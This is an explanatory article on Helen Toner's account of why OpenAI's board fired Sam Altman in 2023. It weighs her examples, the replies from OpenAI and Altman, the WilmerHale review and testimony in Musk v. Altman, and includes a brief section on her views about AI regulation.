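# Helen Toner's TED AI Show account of why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman

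## The firing of Sam Altman and what Toner said about it

Helen Toner is an Australian AI policy researcher who sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2021 until November 2023. That month, she and three other directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to take him back. Toner explained the decision in *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, an episode of the podcast The TED AI Show released on 28 May 2024. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied.

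OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later built a commercial business and took billions of dollars from Microsoft, but the nonprofit's board still governed the whole company. Unlike an ordinary company board, which answers to shareholders, this board had to put OpenAI's mission first. The mission was that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) should benefit all of humanity, and the board could dismiss the chief executive if it thought the mission required it.

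OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and chaired the board. The four who voted to fire Altman were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Toner, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET); Tasha McCauley, a robotics engineer and entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

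The board announced the dismissal on Friday 17 November. Its statement gave only one reason, that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which it said hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities, and it included no examples. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023) reproduced the statement and called it scathing by the standards of corporate boards.

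On the Monday, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him. Fortune (2023) reported that early on Wednesday 22 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return, with a new board of former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, as the business school IMD noted. D'Angelo stayed on the board although he had voted to dismiss Altman.

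Toner said little in public over the following months. Bilawal Sidhu, the podcast's host, attributes this to an open internal investigation and to advice she had received to keep quiet. The dates only partly support this. OpenAI retained the law firm WilmerHale for the inquiry on 8 December 2023 and summarised the findings in March 2024, so the inquiry does not easily account for her silence in the first days after the firing, when an explanation would have mattered most. Asked about the affair on another podcast, Clearer Thinking's *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025), Toner said only that the reason the board had shared so little was long, complicated and not very interesting.

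On 7 December 2023 the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Toner. According to Fortune, she declined to discuss specifics but said that the firing was about trust rather than AI safety. She also said an OpenAI lawyer had told her that the company might collapse and that she would breach her fiduciary duties (a director's legal obligations to the organisation) if she did not resign at once. She called this intimidation, and said that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

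On 26 May 2024, two days before the podcast appeared, Toner and McCauley published an article in The Economist. They stood by the dismissal and, as quoted in Editor & Publisher, blamed "long-standing patterns of behavior" that they said had undermined oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. They also cited senior leaders who had spoken of a "toxic culture of lying". Toner had recorded the podcast some weeks earlier. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reproduces a post in which she introduced it as her first long interview since the investigation closed. It was her first detailed account of particular episodes under her own name, though some had already reached the newspapers through anonymous sources.

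### Her account

Toner began with the board's purpose, since her complaint depends on it. The directors were there to keep the public mission ahead of profit, and for years, she said, Altman had made that very hard by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and, in some cases, "outright lying to the board". She could not share every example. She gave four:

- OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board in advance, and the directors learned of it on Twitter.
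- Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund carrying the company's name, although he constantly claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.
- On multiple occasions he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so that the directors could not know how well these worked.
- After Toner co-wrote a research paper that seemed to favour Anthropic, a rival company, he lied to other directors to get her off the board.

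Toner uses the word "lying" only in the last of her four examples, so describing all four as lies overstates what she said. She presents the ChatGPT episode and the Startup Fund as omissions, the second of which made an accompanying claim misleading. On safety processes, she alleges that Altman gave inaccurate information but leaves open whether he knew it was inaccurate.

She also played down the quarrel over the paper, the example the press had emphasized most. She said the paper's content had nothing to do with the firing, and that the problem was what Altman told other directors afterwards. By her account, this happened in late October 2023, when the board was already seriously discussing his dismissal. If her dates are right, the quarrel cannot have started that discussion, and the directors who heard about it were already inclined to think the worst of him.

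By that autumn the board had been trying to fix matters with better structures and procedures. Then, mostly in October, two executives whom Toner does not name began to describe experiences with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before. They told the directors that they could not trust him, described a toxic atmosphere and used the phrase "psychological abuse". They did not think he was the right person to lead the company to AGI, and they saw no point in giving him feedback because they did not believe he would change. Toner said that both had since tried to minimise these conversations, but that at the time they had sent screenshots and documents of Altman "lying and being manipulative in different situations", according to a transcript of The TED AI Show.

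After several weeks of discussion, the four concluded that OpenAI needed a different chief executive. They were sure that if Altman suspected this, he would do everything he could to undermine the board before it could act, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. The secrecy probably prevented a pre-emptive fight, but it also meant that on 17 November staff and investors heard a grave accusation without preparation or evidence.

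Toner gave several reasons why most of the staff wanted Altman back. She said people inside the company heard very early that either Altman would return at once, with no accountability and a board of his own choosing, or OpenAI would be destroyed. Neither happened, she said, but fear of the company's destruction led many people to support his return, some because they were about to make a lot of money from a planned sale of employee shares, others because they loved their team or wanted to keep their jobs. She said employees were also afraid of Altman, because some had seen him retaliate against critics and speaking up would have been dangerous if he stayed.

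Toner's remaining answer was about Altman's past. She said that the start-up investor Y Combinator had fired him, which its co-founder Paul Graham denied, and that managers at Loopt, his first company, had twice asked its board to fire him. In her account, this history serves as a reply to the rival view that four particular directors simply could not get on with him, but it does little to explain what OpenAI's staff did in November 2023.

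### The argument from a pattern

Toner said Altman could give an innocuous-sounding explanation for any one of these acts, such as that it was no big deal or that someone had misinterpreted it. But the effect built up over years, until all four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She does not claim that any single act was enough to justify dismissing him.

Outside directors learn about a company mainly from its chief executive, so if they stop believing the chief executive, they no longer know what they are overseeing. An ordinary board might tolerate that for a while if the business did well, but this board existed to provide independent oversight on behalf of the mission, so for Toner the position was impossible. The argument is stronger than it may first appear, because it requires only persistent unreliability, not proof that Altman intended to deceive anyone.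 On this reading, the November statement was a fairly exact summary of the problem rather than a vague insult, because Altman's lack of candor kept the board from doing its job.

Small incidents can add up to a strong case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a director thinks a given lapse is twice as likely from a chief executive who habitually manages what the board knows as from one who is merely busy. One lapse doubles the odds that the chief executive is the first kind, which is weak evidence and easily explained away. Six independent lapses of the same weight multiply the odds by 2⁶, or 64. A director who began with a suspicion of one in twenty (odds of 1 to 19) would end at 64 to 19, or about 77 per cent, even if none of the lapses was scandalous.

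But the multiplication is only valid if the lapses are independent. Three lapses that share a cause, such as a general habit of shipping products without paperwork, count for little more than one. The director also has to count the times the chief executive was forthcoming, since each of those lowers the odds again. Toner served for two and a half years and could attempt this tally, but a listener can't, because they know of only four incidents, have been told there were more, and have no idea how many times Altman told the board what it needed to know.

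*An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, the most careful sceptical response, is an online essay that examines her claims one at a time. It accepts that the four directors lost confidence in Altman but leaves open whether they were justified. The essay finds no "smoking gun". It answers the objection that a pattern of misconduct needs no smoking gun by arguing that a pattern would still need plenty of solid evidence of moderately serious incidents, and that much of the public evidence is ambiguous.

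That is a fair standard for outsiders, but it doesn't imply that whatever Toner kept private is weaker. She said only that these were examples she could share. Cases that involve other people's confidences or company documents might be much worse or quite trivial, and listeners can't tell which from the interview.

The innocent explanations are also a problem for Toner. If every plausible explanation from Altman counts as further evidence that he was slippery, nothing he said could have cleared him. This problem can be avoided by checking some of his explanations against other sources, which is possible in principle for two of her examples. Company records would show what safety checks took place, and fellow directors would know whether he had reported their views correctly. Those two examples should carry more weight than the ChatGPT launch, where the fact is simple and the dispute is about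 how much it mattered.

The agreement of four directors somewhat strengthens Toner's account, because they came from different lines of work and one of them saw Altman daily. But they had discussed the matter intensively for weeks, so their votes were not independent judgments of the evidence. Sutskever also said within days that he regretted his part in the board's actions, though that does not mean he had believed Altman.

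A board that rightly distrusts its chief executive can take steps short of dismissing him, such as asking for written notice of product launches or hearing regularly from other executives. Toner would presumably reply that the board had been trying such things, and that the October conversations ended hope of improvement. But those conversations are also evidence that directors could learn about the company from people other than Altman, so "impossible" seems too strong. Oversight that depends on frightened subordinates and comes years late is a poor substitute for an honest chief executive, and that more modest claim would still support replacing him.

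A case of this kind is also hard to make to people outside the board. Toner told Clearer Thinking in 2025 that the more people have to accept a decision, the more obvious or egregious the grounds must be, so some people who perhaps ought to lose their jobs will keep them. Four votes were formally enough to fire Altman, but in practice the board also needed the staff and Microsoft to accept the decision, and they had not gone through the years in which the four directors formed their judgement.

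### The rest of the episode

All of this takes up less than eight of the episode's forty minutes. Most of the rest is about AI policy. Sidhu introduces that topic by saying one could argue that the OpenAI saga shows that trying to do good and regulating yourself is not enough, and he suggests they discuss why regulations are needed. Toner accepts the suggestion and talks about loans, parole and housing, where people need some recourse when an automated system gets a decision wrong. Her case for regulation in the episode does not rest on what happened at OpenAI.

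Toner does not argue for regulating every use of AI. She says it doesn't matter if Spotify's software picks the wrong songs, and she expects people to largely adapt to voice-cloning scams, as they did to earlier frauds. She would not ban facial recognition outright, but she wants tighter limits on private uses, such as Madison Square Garden's use of it to bar lawyers whose firms are suing its parent company. She thinks much existing law already covers AI, including anti-discrimination and banking rules, and that the agencies in charge may mainly need more staff or slightly wider powers.

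Toner considers the most advanced systems the hardest to regulate, because experts disagree so much about where the technology is going that legislators cannot tell whom to believe. She therefore prefers measures that produce information. One example is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of especially advanced models to report certain facts to the government but not to seek its permission. Another is public funding for the science of measuring what AI systems can do. She says companies should be part of the discussion without dominating it. In her talk at the TED conference in Vancouver that spring, she went a little further and called for outside auditors so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework", as OODA Loop reported.

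Toner draws Sidhu's conclusion herself in The Economist. She and McCauley wrote there that they had once thought OpenAI could govern itself, but that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024). They asked governments to build effective regulation now, but warned that bad rules could burden small companies and that large companies might shape the rules to keep competitors out.

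Eleven days after the firing, when the public knew almost nothing of the board's reasons, *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* (Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2023) had already concluded that commercial pressure had overwhelmed OpenAI's governance. Toner's account supports this conclusion less directly than one might expect. She describes Altman's lack of candour before 17 November but does not say that profit caused it. Money enters her account after the firing, with the planned share sale, and Microsoft's offer of jobs added to the pressure. The evidence for the conclusion therefore lies mainly in the five days it took to reverse the board's decision.

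A critique in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, suggested a different explanation from Toner's. It described a board with limited experience that had lost three members and seemed unable to replace them. On that view, a stronger board might have held firm, and the episode is evidence against this board more than against self-governance in general.

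## How OpenAI and Altman answered

The TED AI Show sent Altman a transcript of the interview a couple of hours before it finished the episode and invited him to respond. Bret Taylor, the new chair of OpenAI's board, replied instead, and Sidhu read his statement at the end of the episode. Taylor said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He said an independent committee had already reviewed the events of November with the law firm WilmerHale and found that the firing was not based on concerns about, among other things, product safety, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. He added that over 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's return.

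Taylor did not mention any of Toner's four examples, but he had only a couple of hours to answer, so the omission proves little. He and Lawrence Summers had several days to prepare their reply to Toner and McCauley's article. In the reply, which The Economist published on 30 May 2024, they did not accept the two women's claims about events at OpenAI, pointed out that both had given the WilmerHale review ample input, and rejected the charges of a toxic culture of lying and psychological abuse. They wrote that in six months of working with him, Altman had been "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" and had always treated his managers as colleagues, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). They addressed only one of Toner's examples, ChatGPT, which they described as a research project built on an older model.

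Their praise is first-hand evidence from two experienced directors who, by their own account, dealt with the company almost daily. But it covers the six months after Altman was fired over his candour and then reinstated, and lawyers were investigating him for half of that time. Most people would be forthcoming in that position. Directors also can't easily vouch for a chief executive's openness, because they don't notice what nobody tells them. Toner's board, for example, had no complaint about the Startup Fund while it didn't know that Altman owned it.

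Altman himself answered the same day, when Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, interviewed him by video link at a United Nations conference in Geneva. Thompson asked whether the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. "I respectfully, but very significantly, disagree with her recollection of events," Altman said, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). He said Toner genuinely cared about a good outcome from AGI and that OpenAI had talked a lot with its board about a release plan, but he did not want to get into "a line-by-line refutation".

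This goes further than Taylor did, since disputing Toner's recollection means disputing facts. But Altman did not say which facts he thought Toner had wrong, so nobody can check his denial. He may have had decent reasons for holding back, since a chief executive gains little from a public quarrel with a former director, and the details might have embarrassed other people. SecurityWeek took a less charitable view in *OpenAI's Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit*.

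### Altman's testimony

Altman said more under oath on 12 May 2026, when he testified in Oakland in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, had sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) recounts. His lawyers spent much of the trial on the firing because it let them attack Altman's honesty.

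Altman testified that the firing had completely shocked him. According to the courtroom notes of The Verge's reporters, Lopatto and Field (2026), he said the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and that they would not get into why. He warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and they answered that it was too late to stop. He said he was very angry and was tempted by the idea of doing pure research at Microsoft. He said he came back because he cared about the mission and the people, though he expected to have to "clean up a mess I didn't make". He said of his relations with the board, "I feel badly for the misunderstandings".

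Musk's lawyer Steven Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Molo then told him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. Altman said he had heard people say that.

His complaint about the missing reasons is strong, because nobody can answer an accusation without knowing what it is. In using the word "misunderstandings", he concedes that he and the directors came away from some exchanges believing different things, but denies that he intended this. Much of Toner's argument does not depend on his intent, so this denial does not answer it.

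Altman had been a little more open with Ronan Farrow, who spent a year and a half investigating him for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that Altman did not dismiss the complaints as baseless. According to Farrow, Altman attributed them to a tendency to please people and avoid conflict. He admitted that this had caused him problems, particularly earlier in his career, but said he had at least partly moved past it. This may be his best defence, since a chief executive who tells each person what they want to hear could do most of what Toner described without planning any of it. The explanation fits her last example less well, because she accuses him of telling other directors falsehoods in order to remove her.

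### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI has relied mainly on the WilmerHale review rather than on Altman's word. Farrow says the departing directors demanded an investigation as a condition of leaving. *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, which contains messages to staff from Altman and Taylor, committed the company to one. Altman wrote that the new directors would oversee "an independent review of recent events", and Taylor promised an independent committee of the board for the review. Altman was at the centre of that review, but before it began Taylor told staff in the same message that the board was "thrilled" to have him back leading the company.

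The committee consisted of Taylor and Summers. They interviewed several law firms before choosing Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin of WilmerHale.

There is a reasonable case for the committee's independence. Neither Taylor nor Summers had sat on the board that fired Altman, and D'Angelo, who had, was not on the committee. WilmerHale is a prominent firm with a record of large corporate investigations. But Farrow says Altman helped install both Taylor and Summers. They owed their seats to the agreement that brought him back, and a finding that he had to go would have reopened a crisis in which most of the staff had threatened to leave. This doesn't show that the lawyers softened their conclusions, but the committee had reasons to hope for a finding that let Altman stay.

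WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary prepared for release by the committee, with these findings:

- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the firing.
- The November statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales".
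- The old board believed that its actions would ease internal management problems, and did not expect them to destabilise the company.
- The decision did not stem from worries about whether products were safe or secure, how fast OpenAI was developing its technology, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers or business partners.
- The old board acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman an opportunity to address its concerns.
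- The old board "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The finding about the hurried process supports what Altman later said in court. Taylor was kinder to the old board on a call with reporters, saying the review had concluded that it acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The published summary does not include that phrase. The AI critic Gary Marcus also defended the board's good faith in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. He argued that directors who gave up their own seats and restored Altman, rather than let the company dissolve, had plainly wanted to preserve it.

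### How far the findings answer Toner

Taylor argued against Toner mainly by listing concerns that had not caused the firing. Toner's accusation was that Altman misled the board, and the list doesn't contradict it, because it mentions statements to investors, customers and business partners but not to directors. She had already said in December 2023 that the firing was about trust rather than safety. Her example about safety processes concerns what Altman told the board about them, and she did not claim that a particular OpenAI product was dangerous.

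In The Economist, Taylor and Summers overstated WilmerHale's finding. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, but the summary refers only to product safety and security. The difference became important at the trial, where Sutskever testified about a report he had prepared at other directors' request. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating conditions at OpenAI that did not favour building AGI safely. The board relied partly on that report when it voted, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). A director could hold that view of OpenAI's long-term work and still have no complaint about the safety of ChatGPT, so WilmerHale's finding and Sutskever's testimony may both be right, though the broader claim in The Economist is harder to reconcile with his testimony.

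WilmerHale's finding on the November statement gives Toner more support. The old board had said it fired Altman for his lack of candour, and WilmerHale concluded that this accurately described the board's thinking. That counts against the theory that candour was a cover story, including the speculation that a technical advance had frightened the directors. Hetzner reports that Toner also disputed that speculation.

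But WilmerHale could have reached the same conclusion about the board's reasons even if the four directors had sincerely but wrongly believed Altman was dishonest. OpenAI published no finding on whether he withheld information, misrepresented events or lied to the board, as Toner alleged. The summary Taylor cited therefore neither proves nor refutes her accusations.

Conduct mandates removal if a board would fail in its duty by keeping the person on, as it would after proven fraud. Much other conduct leaves the board a choice, and WilmerHale evidently placed Altman's there. Similarly, two employers who see the same doubtful books, without proof of theft, could reasonably differ on whether to fire the bookkeeper. The phrase "did not mandate removal" therefore falls short of an acquittal. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) suggested an acquittal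 in its headline, but its text more carefully said he was cleared of wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired".

So the finding is compatible with Altman having been evasive, careless or entirely candid. It favours him somewhat, because lawyers with access to a great many documents apparently found nothing so serious that any board would have had to dismiss him. It is also hard to reconcile with Toner's claim that the board's position had become impossible, since an impossible position would presumably have required a change. Her more modest claim, that the directors had good enough reason to want another chief executive, requires only that they had discretion to replace him, and WilmerHale said they did. OpenAI did not explain what conduct would have mandated removal, so it is difficult to say how far short of that the lawyers judged Altman's conduct to be.

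The directors, not the lawyers, endorsed Altman. Taylor and Summers recommended that the board stand by his rehiring, and Taylor announced that it had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. That board included D'Angelo, one of the four people who had fired Altman. His support is perhaps the company's strongest point, because he knew the old board's reasons at first hand. However, a second dismissal in March 2024 might well have wrecked the company, and D'Angelo could have supported Altman for that reason without changing his mind about the first dismissal.

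### The missing report

A detailed report might have settled much of this, but Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that WilmerHale had produced no written report. Farrow told The Verge that they had confirmed the findings were "kept to oral briefings", and that the public received only a press release of about 800 words. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with this, since it mentions several WilmerHale briefings to the committee but no written report. Press coverage in March 2024 had implied that a report existed, with OODA Loop writing that the lawyers had submitted their report and that OpenAI had not published it.

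Farrow contrasted this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which he said led to published reports hundreds of pages long. That is a demanding standard for OpenAI, which was private and still in business, while Enron and WorldCom were listed companies that had collapsed in accounting scandals.

Taylor and Summers repeatedly cited the review in public against Toner, but outsiders had no way to check whether the evidence behind it answered her. The committee arguably didn't need a written report to decide whether Altman should stay, because its two directors could question the lawyers directly. Opponents in a lawsuit may also try to obtain such a report, and witnesses may speak less freely if they expect to see their words in print. These would be good reasons not to have a written report if OpenAI had treated the review as private advice.

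The lack of a document may also have left some of OpenAI's own directors uninformed. Three new members joined the board when it announced the findings. Altman told Farrow he believed everyone who joined after the review had received the oral briefing, but a person with direct knowledge told Farrow this was a lie. Farrow thinks what Altman told him was untrue but allows that Altman may have been misinformed. Farrow also said some board members thought the briefing should have happened.

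Taylor, who heard WilmerHale's briefings, began testifying in Musk v. Altman on 11 May 2026, but Piedmont Exedra reported no testimony from him about the review that day.

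## What the board was told about ChatGPT, the Startup Fund and safety checks

With no written report from WilmerHale, most of the later evidence on Toner's examples comes from the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. Musk had given OpenAI roughly $38 million in its early years, and accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. According to Bloomberg, he wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of a restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025, and the removal of both men from its leadership.

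The firing helped Musk's lawyers attack Altman's honesty and argue that the nonprofit had lost control of its own business. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight of the commercial arm. Musk lost in May 2026 because he had brought his claims too late. The case ended without a decision on their merits, so no court has weighed the sworn testimony.

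Most of the important witnesses had reasons to favour one side. Altman was defending his job. Musk owns xAI, a competitor, and OpenAI argued that he had sued mainly to damage a rival. Toner and McCauley were not parties to the case, but both had left the board over a decision they have defended in public ever since. It is harder to tell which side Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, favoured. Her evidence hurt Altman, but she testified that she had wanted him back in November 2023 and that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to Lopatto and Field.

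Shivon Zilis had the closest ties to Musk. She sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023, and Fortune (2026) describes her as an executive at his company Neuralink and the mother of four of his children. Local News Matters (2026) reported that after Musk left the board, she asked him whether to stay "close and friendly" with the other founders to keep information flowing, and he said yes. She testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him once she became a director. Altman said he had kept her on the board partly to stay on good terms with Musk, though he also valued her advice.

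### ChatGPT

In a video deposition that Musk's lawyers played on 6 May 2026, Toner repeated under oath that she had learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She said she was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". The episode led her to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

Her lack of surprise fits the pattern she alleges, since it suggests that silence from management was already normal a year after she joined. It also suggests that the launch did not shock her much at the time, so ChatGPT's prominence in the podcast may be partly due to the product's later fame.

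Altman's reply in Geneva mostly gave context. He said OpenAI had regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research release and had not expected what followed. GPT-3.5, the model underneath it, had been available for about eight months. OpenAI had also finished training the more powerful GPT-4 and was working out how to release it gradually. Altman said the company had discussed a release plan with the board, and he may have meant this one.

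None of this contradicts Toner, since a director could have heard a great deal about plans for GPT-4 and still have learned of ChatGPT from Twitter. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* reads Altman as accepting her basic claim. That seems right, because if he had told the directors about the launch, he could have said so. His answer also weakens his position slightly, because if the board regularly discussed releases, he had an obvious occasion to mention this one.

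The argument about low expectations is better. The evaluation quotes a report in The Atlantic that many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, did not realise ChatGPT had launched. Some of those who did know had started a betting pool on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. This is good evidence that Altman was not hiding a product he knew would be historic. It is weaker evidence that the board had no reason to care. Developers had been able to build on GPT-3.5 since March 2022, but ChatGPT gave the public direct access to a version of it, and directors responsible for the mission might have wanted to know that even if they expected few users. Since some safety staff didn't know about the launch either, the failure to tell the board looks like the result of haste rather than a plan to keep directors uninformed, but it also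 raises concerns about how OpenAI prepared the launch.

Zilis testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about such a thing happening "without any semblance of board communication", a complaint Toner had not mentioned in the podcast. It was the first concern about Altman that Zilis had raised internally. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* also reported her remarks.

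"Entire" is probably an exaggeration, because Altman and Brockman were on the board and the complaint was about them. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy also spent much of her cross-examination of Zilis on answers that differed from her earlier deposition, and remarked sarcastically on her recovered "long-lost memories". But Zilis considered Altman a friend and sent him a message of support after the firing. She had left the board before the firing, so she had no vote to justify. Her ties to Musk matter most to the "extreme concern", because she is the main witness for it. They matter little to whether the board had advance notice, since Altman has not said that it did.

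By the evaluation's test, the lack of notice would be serious if it broke "a specific rule or expectation set by the board". In 2024 nobody had made such a rule public, and neither Toner nor Zilis identified one in the reported testimony.

That test is sensible for misconduct but rather strict for candour. Directors can't write a rule about a product they don't know exists, and a chief executive's duty to keep them informed extends beyond what they have thought to ask for. It would be more useful to compare the omission with what else Altman told the board that autumn. It looks selective if he brought them minor hiring decisions but left out a public chatbot, and ordinary if they met rarely and discussed only financing and long-term strategy. The minutes might show which, but they are not public.

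Zilis's evidence also bears on the test. If she is right that the directors protested, Altman knew from then on that they expected to hear about important launches, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A later failure to tell them about a release would be harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

### The Startup Fund

Nobody disputes that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. He held the position of general partner, who in a typical venture fund controls money that comes mostly from investors. The fund's legal structure was complex, and OpenAI (2025), in its formal answer to Musk's lawsuit, listed eleven of the fund's companies and partnerships among the defendants.

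In February 2024 OpenAI said it had wanted to start quickly, its structure made it easiest to put the fund in Altman's name, and it had always meant this to be temporary. In April 2024, the month before the podcast appeared, news came that he no longer owned the fund. Altman gave a more specific reason for the arrangement in court in 2026. Lopatto and Field quote him as saying that he was the only executive team member without OpenAI equity, and that there would have been "adverse tax consequences" if anyone else had held the position.

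These explanations are compatible, since a tax problem could have made Altman the easiest choice. By his own account, he became the fund's owner because he held no OpenAI equity. That is odd, because holding no equity was presumably also part of his case for being independent of the company's finances.

Whether Altman profited from the fund is a separate question. He testified that he never received any money from it. OpenAI had gone further in 2024, saying he had "no personal investment or financial interest" in it. Venture funds often take years to pay out, so a person with a right to future profits might have received nothing by the time he gave up the fund. OpenAI's statement, if accurate, rules out such a right as well. The evaluation points out that OpenAI made the statement during an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, when a false statement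 would have been risky. This is a reasonable argument for believing OpenAI, but the partnership agreement would be much better evidence.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from a 2025 book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. It says that because Altman personally owned the $175 million fund, OpenAI's investors would not see any profits from it. Those investors had good reason to ask where the profits would go, but this doesn't mean the profits would go to Altman, and the same summary records his claim that he did not benefit.

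The evidence that he did not tell the board is stronger. In Hagey's account, as reported in Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, a director learned by chance in the summer of 2023 that the fund was allegedly not paying out to the investors it should have, and the board took months more to learn that Altman owned it. Hagey interviewed dozens of insiders, who may well have included former directors, so her account may not be independent of Toner's. But neither OpenAI's explanation nor Altman's reported testimony includes a claim that he had told the directors. According to Piedmont Exedra, he did testify that he fully disclosed his conflicts of interest, but he was answering questions about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he had invested.

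The omission would matter even if Altman could not profit from the fund. Whoever controls a venture fund has a say in which companies it backs, and Altman was an active start-up investor himself. The board had to judge his independence, so it would want to know that he legally controlled $175 million under OpenAI's name. If the arrangement was as innocent as OpenAI says, it would also have been easy to explain to the board.

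Toner had also accused Altman of "constantly" denying any financial interest in OpenAI. A search for the evaluation found no such public denial, but Altman often said in public that he had no equity. The best-known example is from a Senate hearing in May 2023, when Senator John Kennedy asked him whether he made a lot of money. Altman answered that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI.

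In cross-examination, Molo challenged Altman on that answer because it left out an indirect interest, which Altman confirmed in court that he has through Y Combinator. A person who owns part of an investor in a company can truthfully say that they have no equity in the company, but not that they have no financial interest in it. Toner's accusation therefore depends on which phrase Altman used in private with the directors. If she remembers it correctly, his statement was inaccurate even without counting the Startup Fund. How much it would have misled them depends partly on the size of the indirect stake and whether they already knew about it.

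Altman has larger interests in companies that do business with OpenAI. He confirmed that he owns about a third of the nuclear fusion company Helion, a stake worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025, according to GeekWire. Zilis testified that a proposal for OpenAI to buy energy from Helion had troubled her as a director because the technology was speculative, and called it "super out of left field". Yet the directors knew that Altman and Brockman had invested in Helion, and neither man voted on the deal. The episode favours Altman on disclosure, but it leaves some concern about his influence. He told the court that he recused himself from the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms, which could have left him a good deal of room to be involved before either.

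### Safety processes

On the podcast, Toner did not name a model or give a date for the "multiple occasions" on which she said Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes. The evaluation concluded in 2024 that her claim might be important but contained nothing that could be checked. More detail has emerged since, and the claim now looks more serious than the one about the ChatGPT launch.

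OpenAI and Microsoft had jointly set up a deployment safety board to review potentially risky models before release. According to the summary of Hagey's excerpt, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Farrow and Marantz's investigation for The New Yorker gave a similar account. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* quotes Farrow as writing that Toner asked for the documentation and found that the most controversial features "had not, in fact" received approval.

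This is very close to what Toner alleged. Altman made a specific statement to the directors about a formal safety check, and a director compared it with the paperwork and found it wrong. Hagey and Farrow may both have relied on Toner or her allies, in which case their accounts add up to little more than one source. But the request for documents and the record of approvals should make it possible to prove or disprove the episode without relying on anyone's memory.

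It still does not establish that Altman lied. He may have repeated what a subordinate told him, or mistaken an informal go-ahead for an approval. Toner's deposition lends some support to that reading. She said the deployment safety board's procedures became "less slapdash" over time, which implies that they were fairly slapdash at first, and loose procedures make it easier to be honestly mistaken about what a group has approved. Altman's own position in court was more general. He did not accept that the board had fired him for lying to it, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

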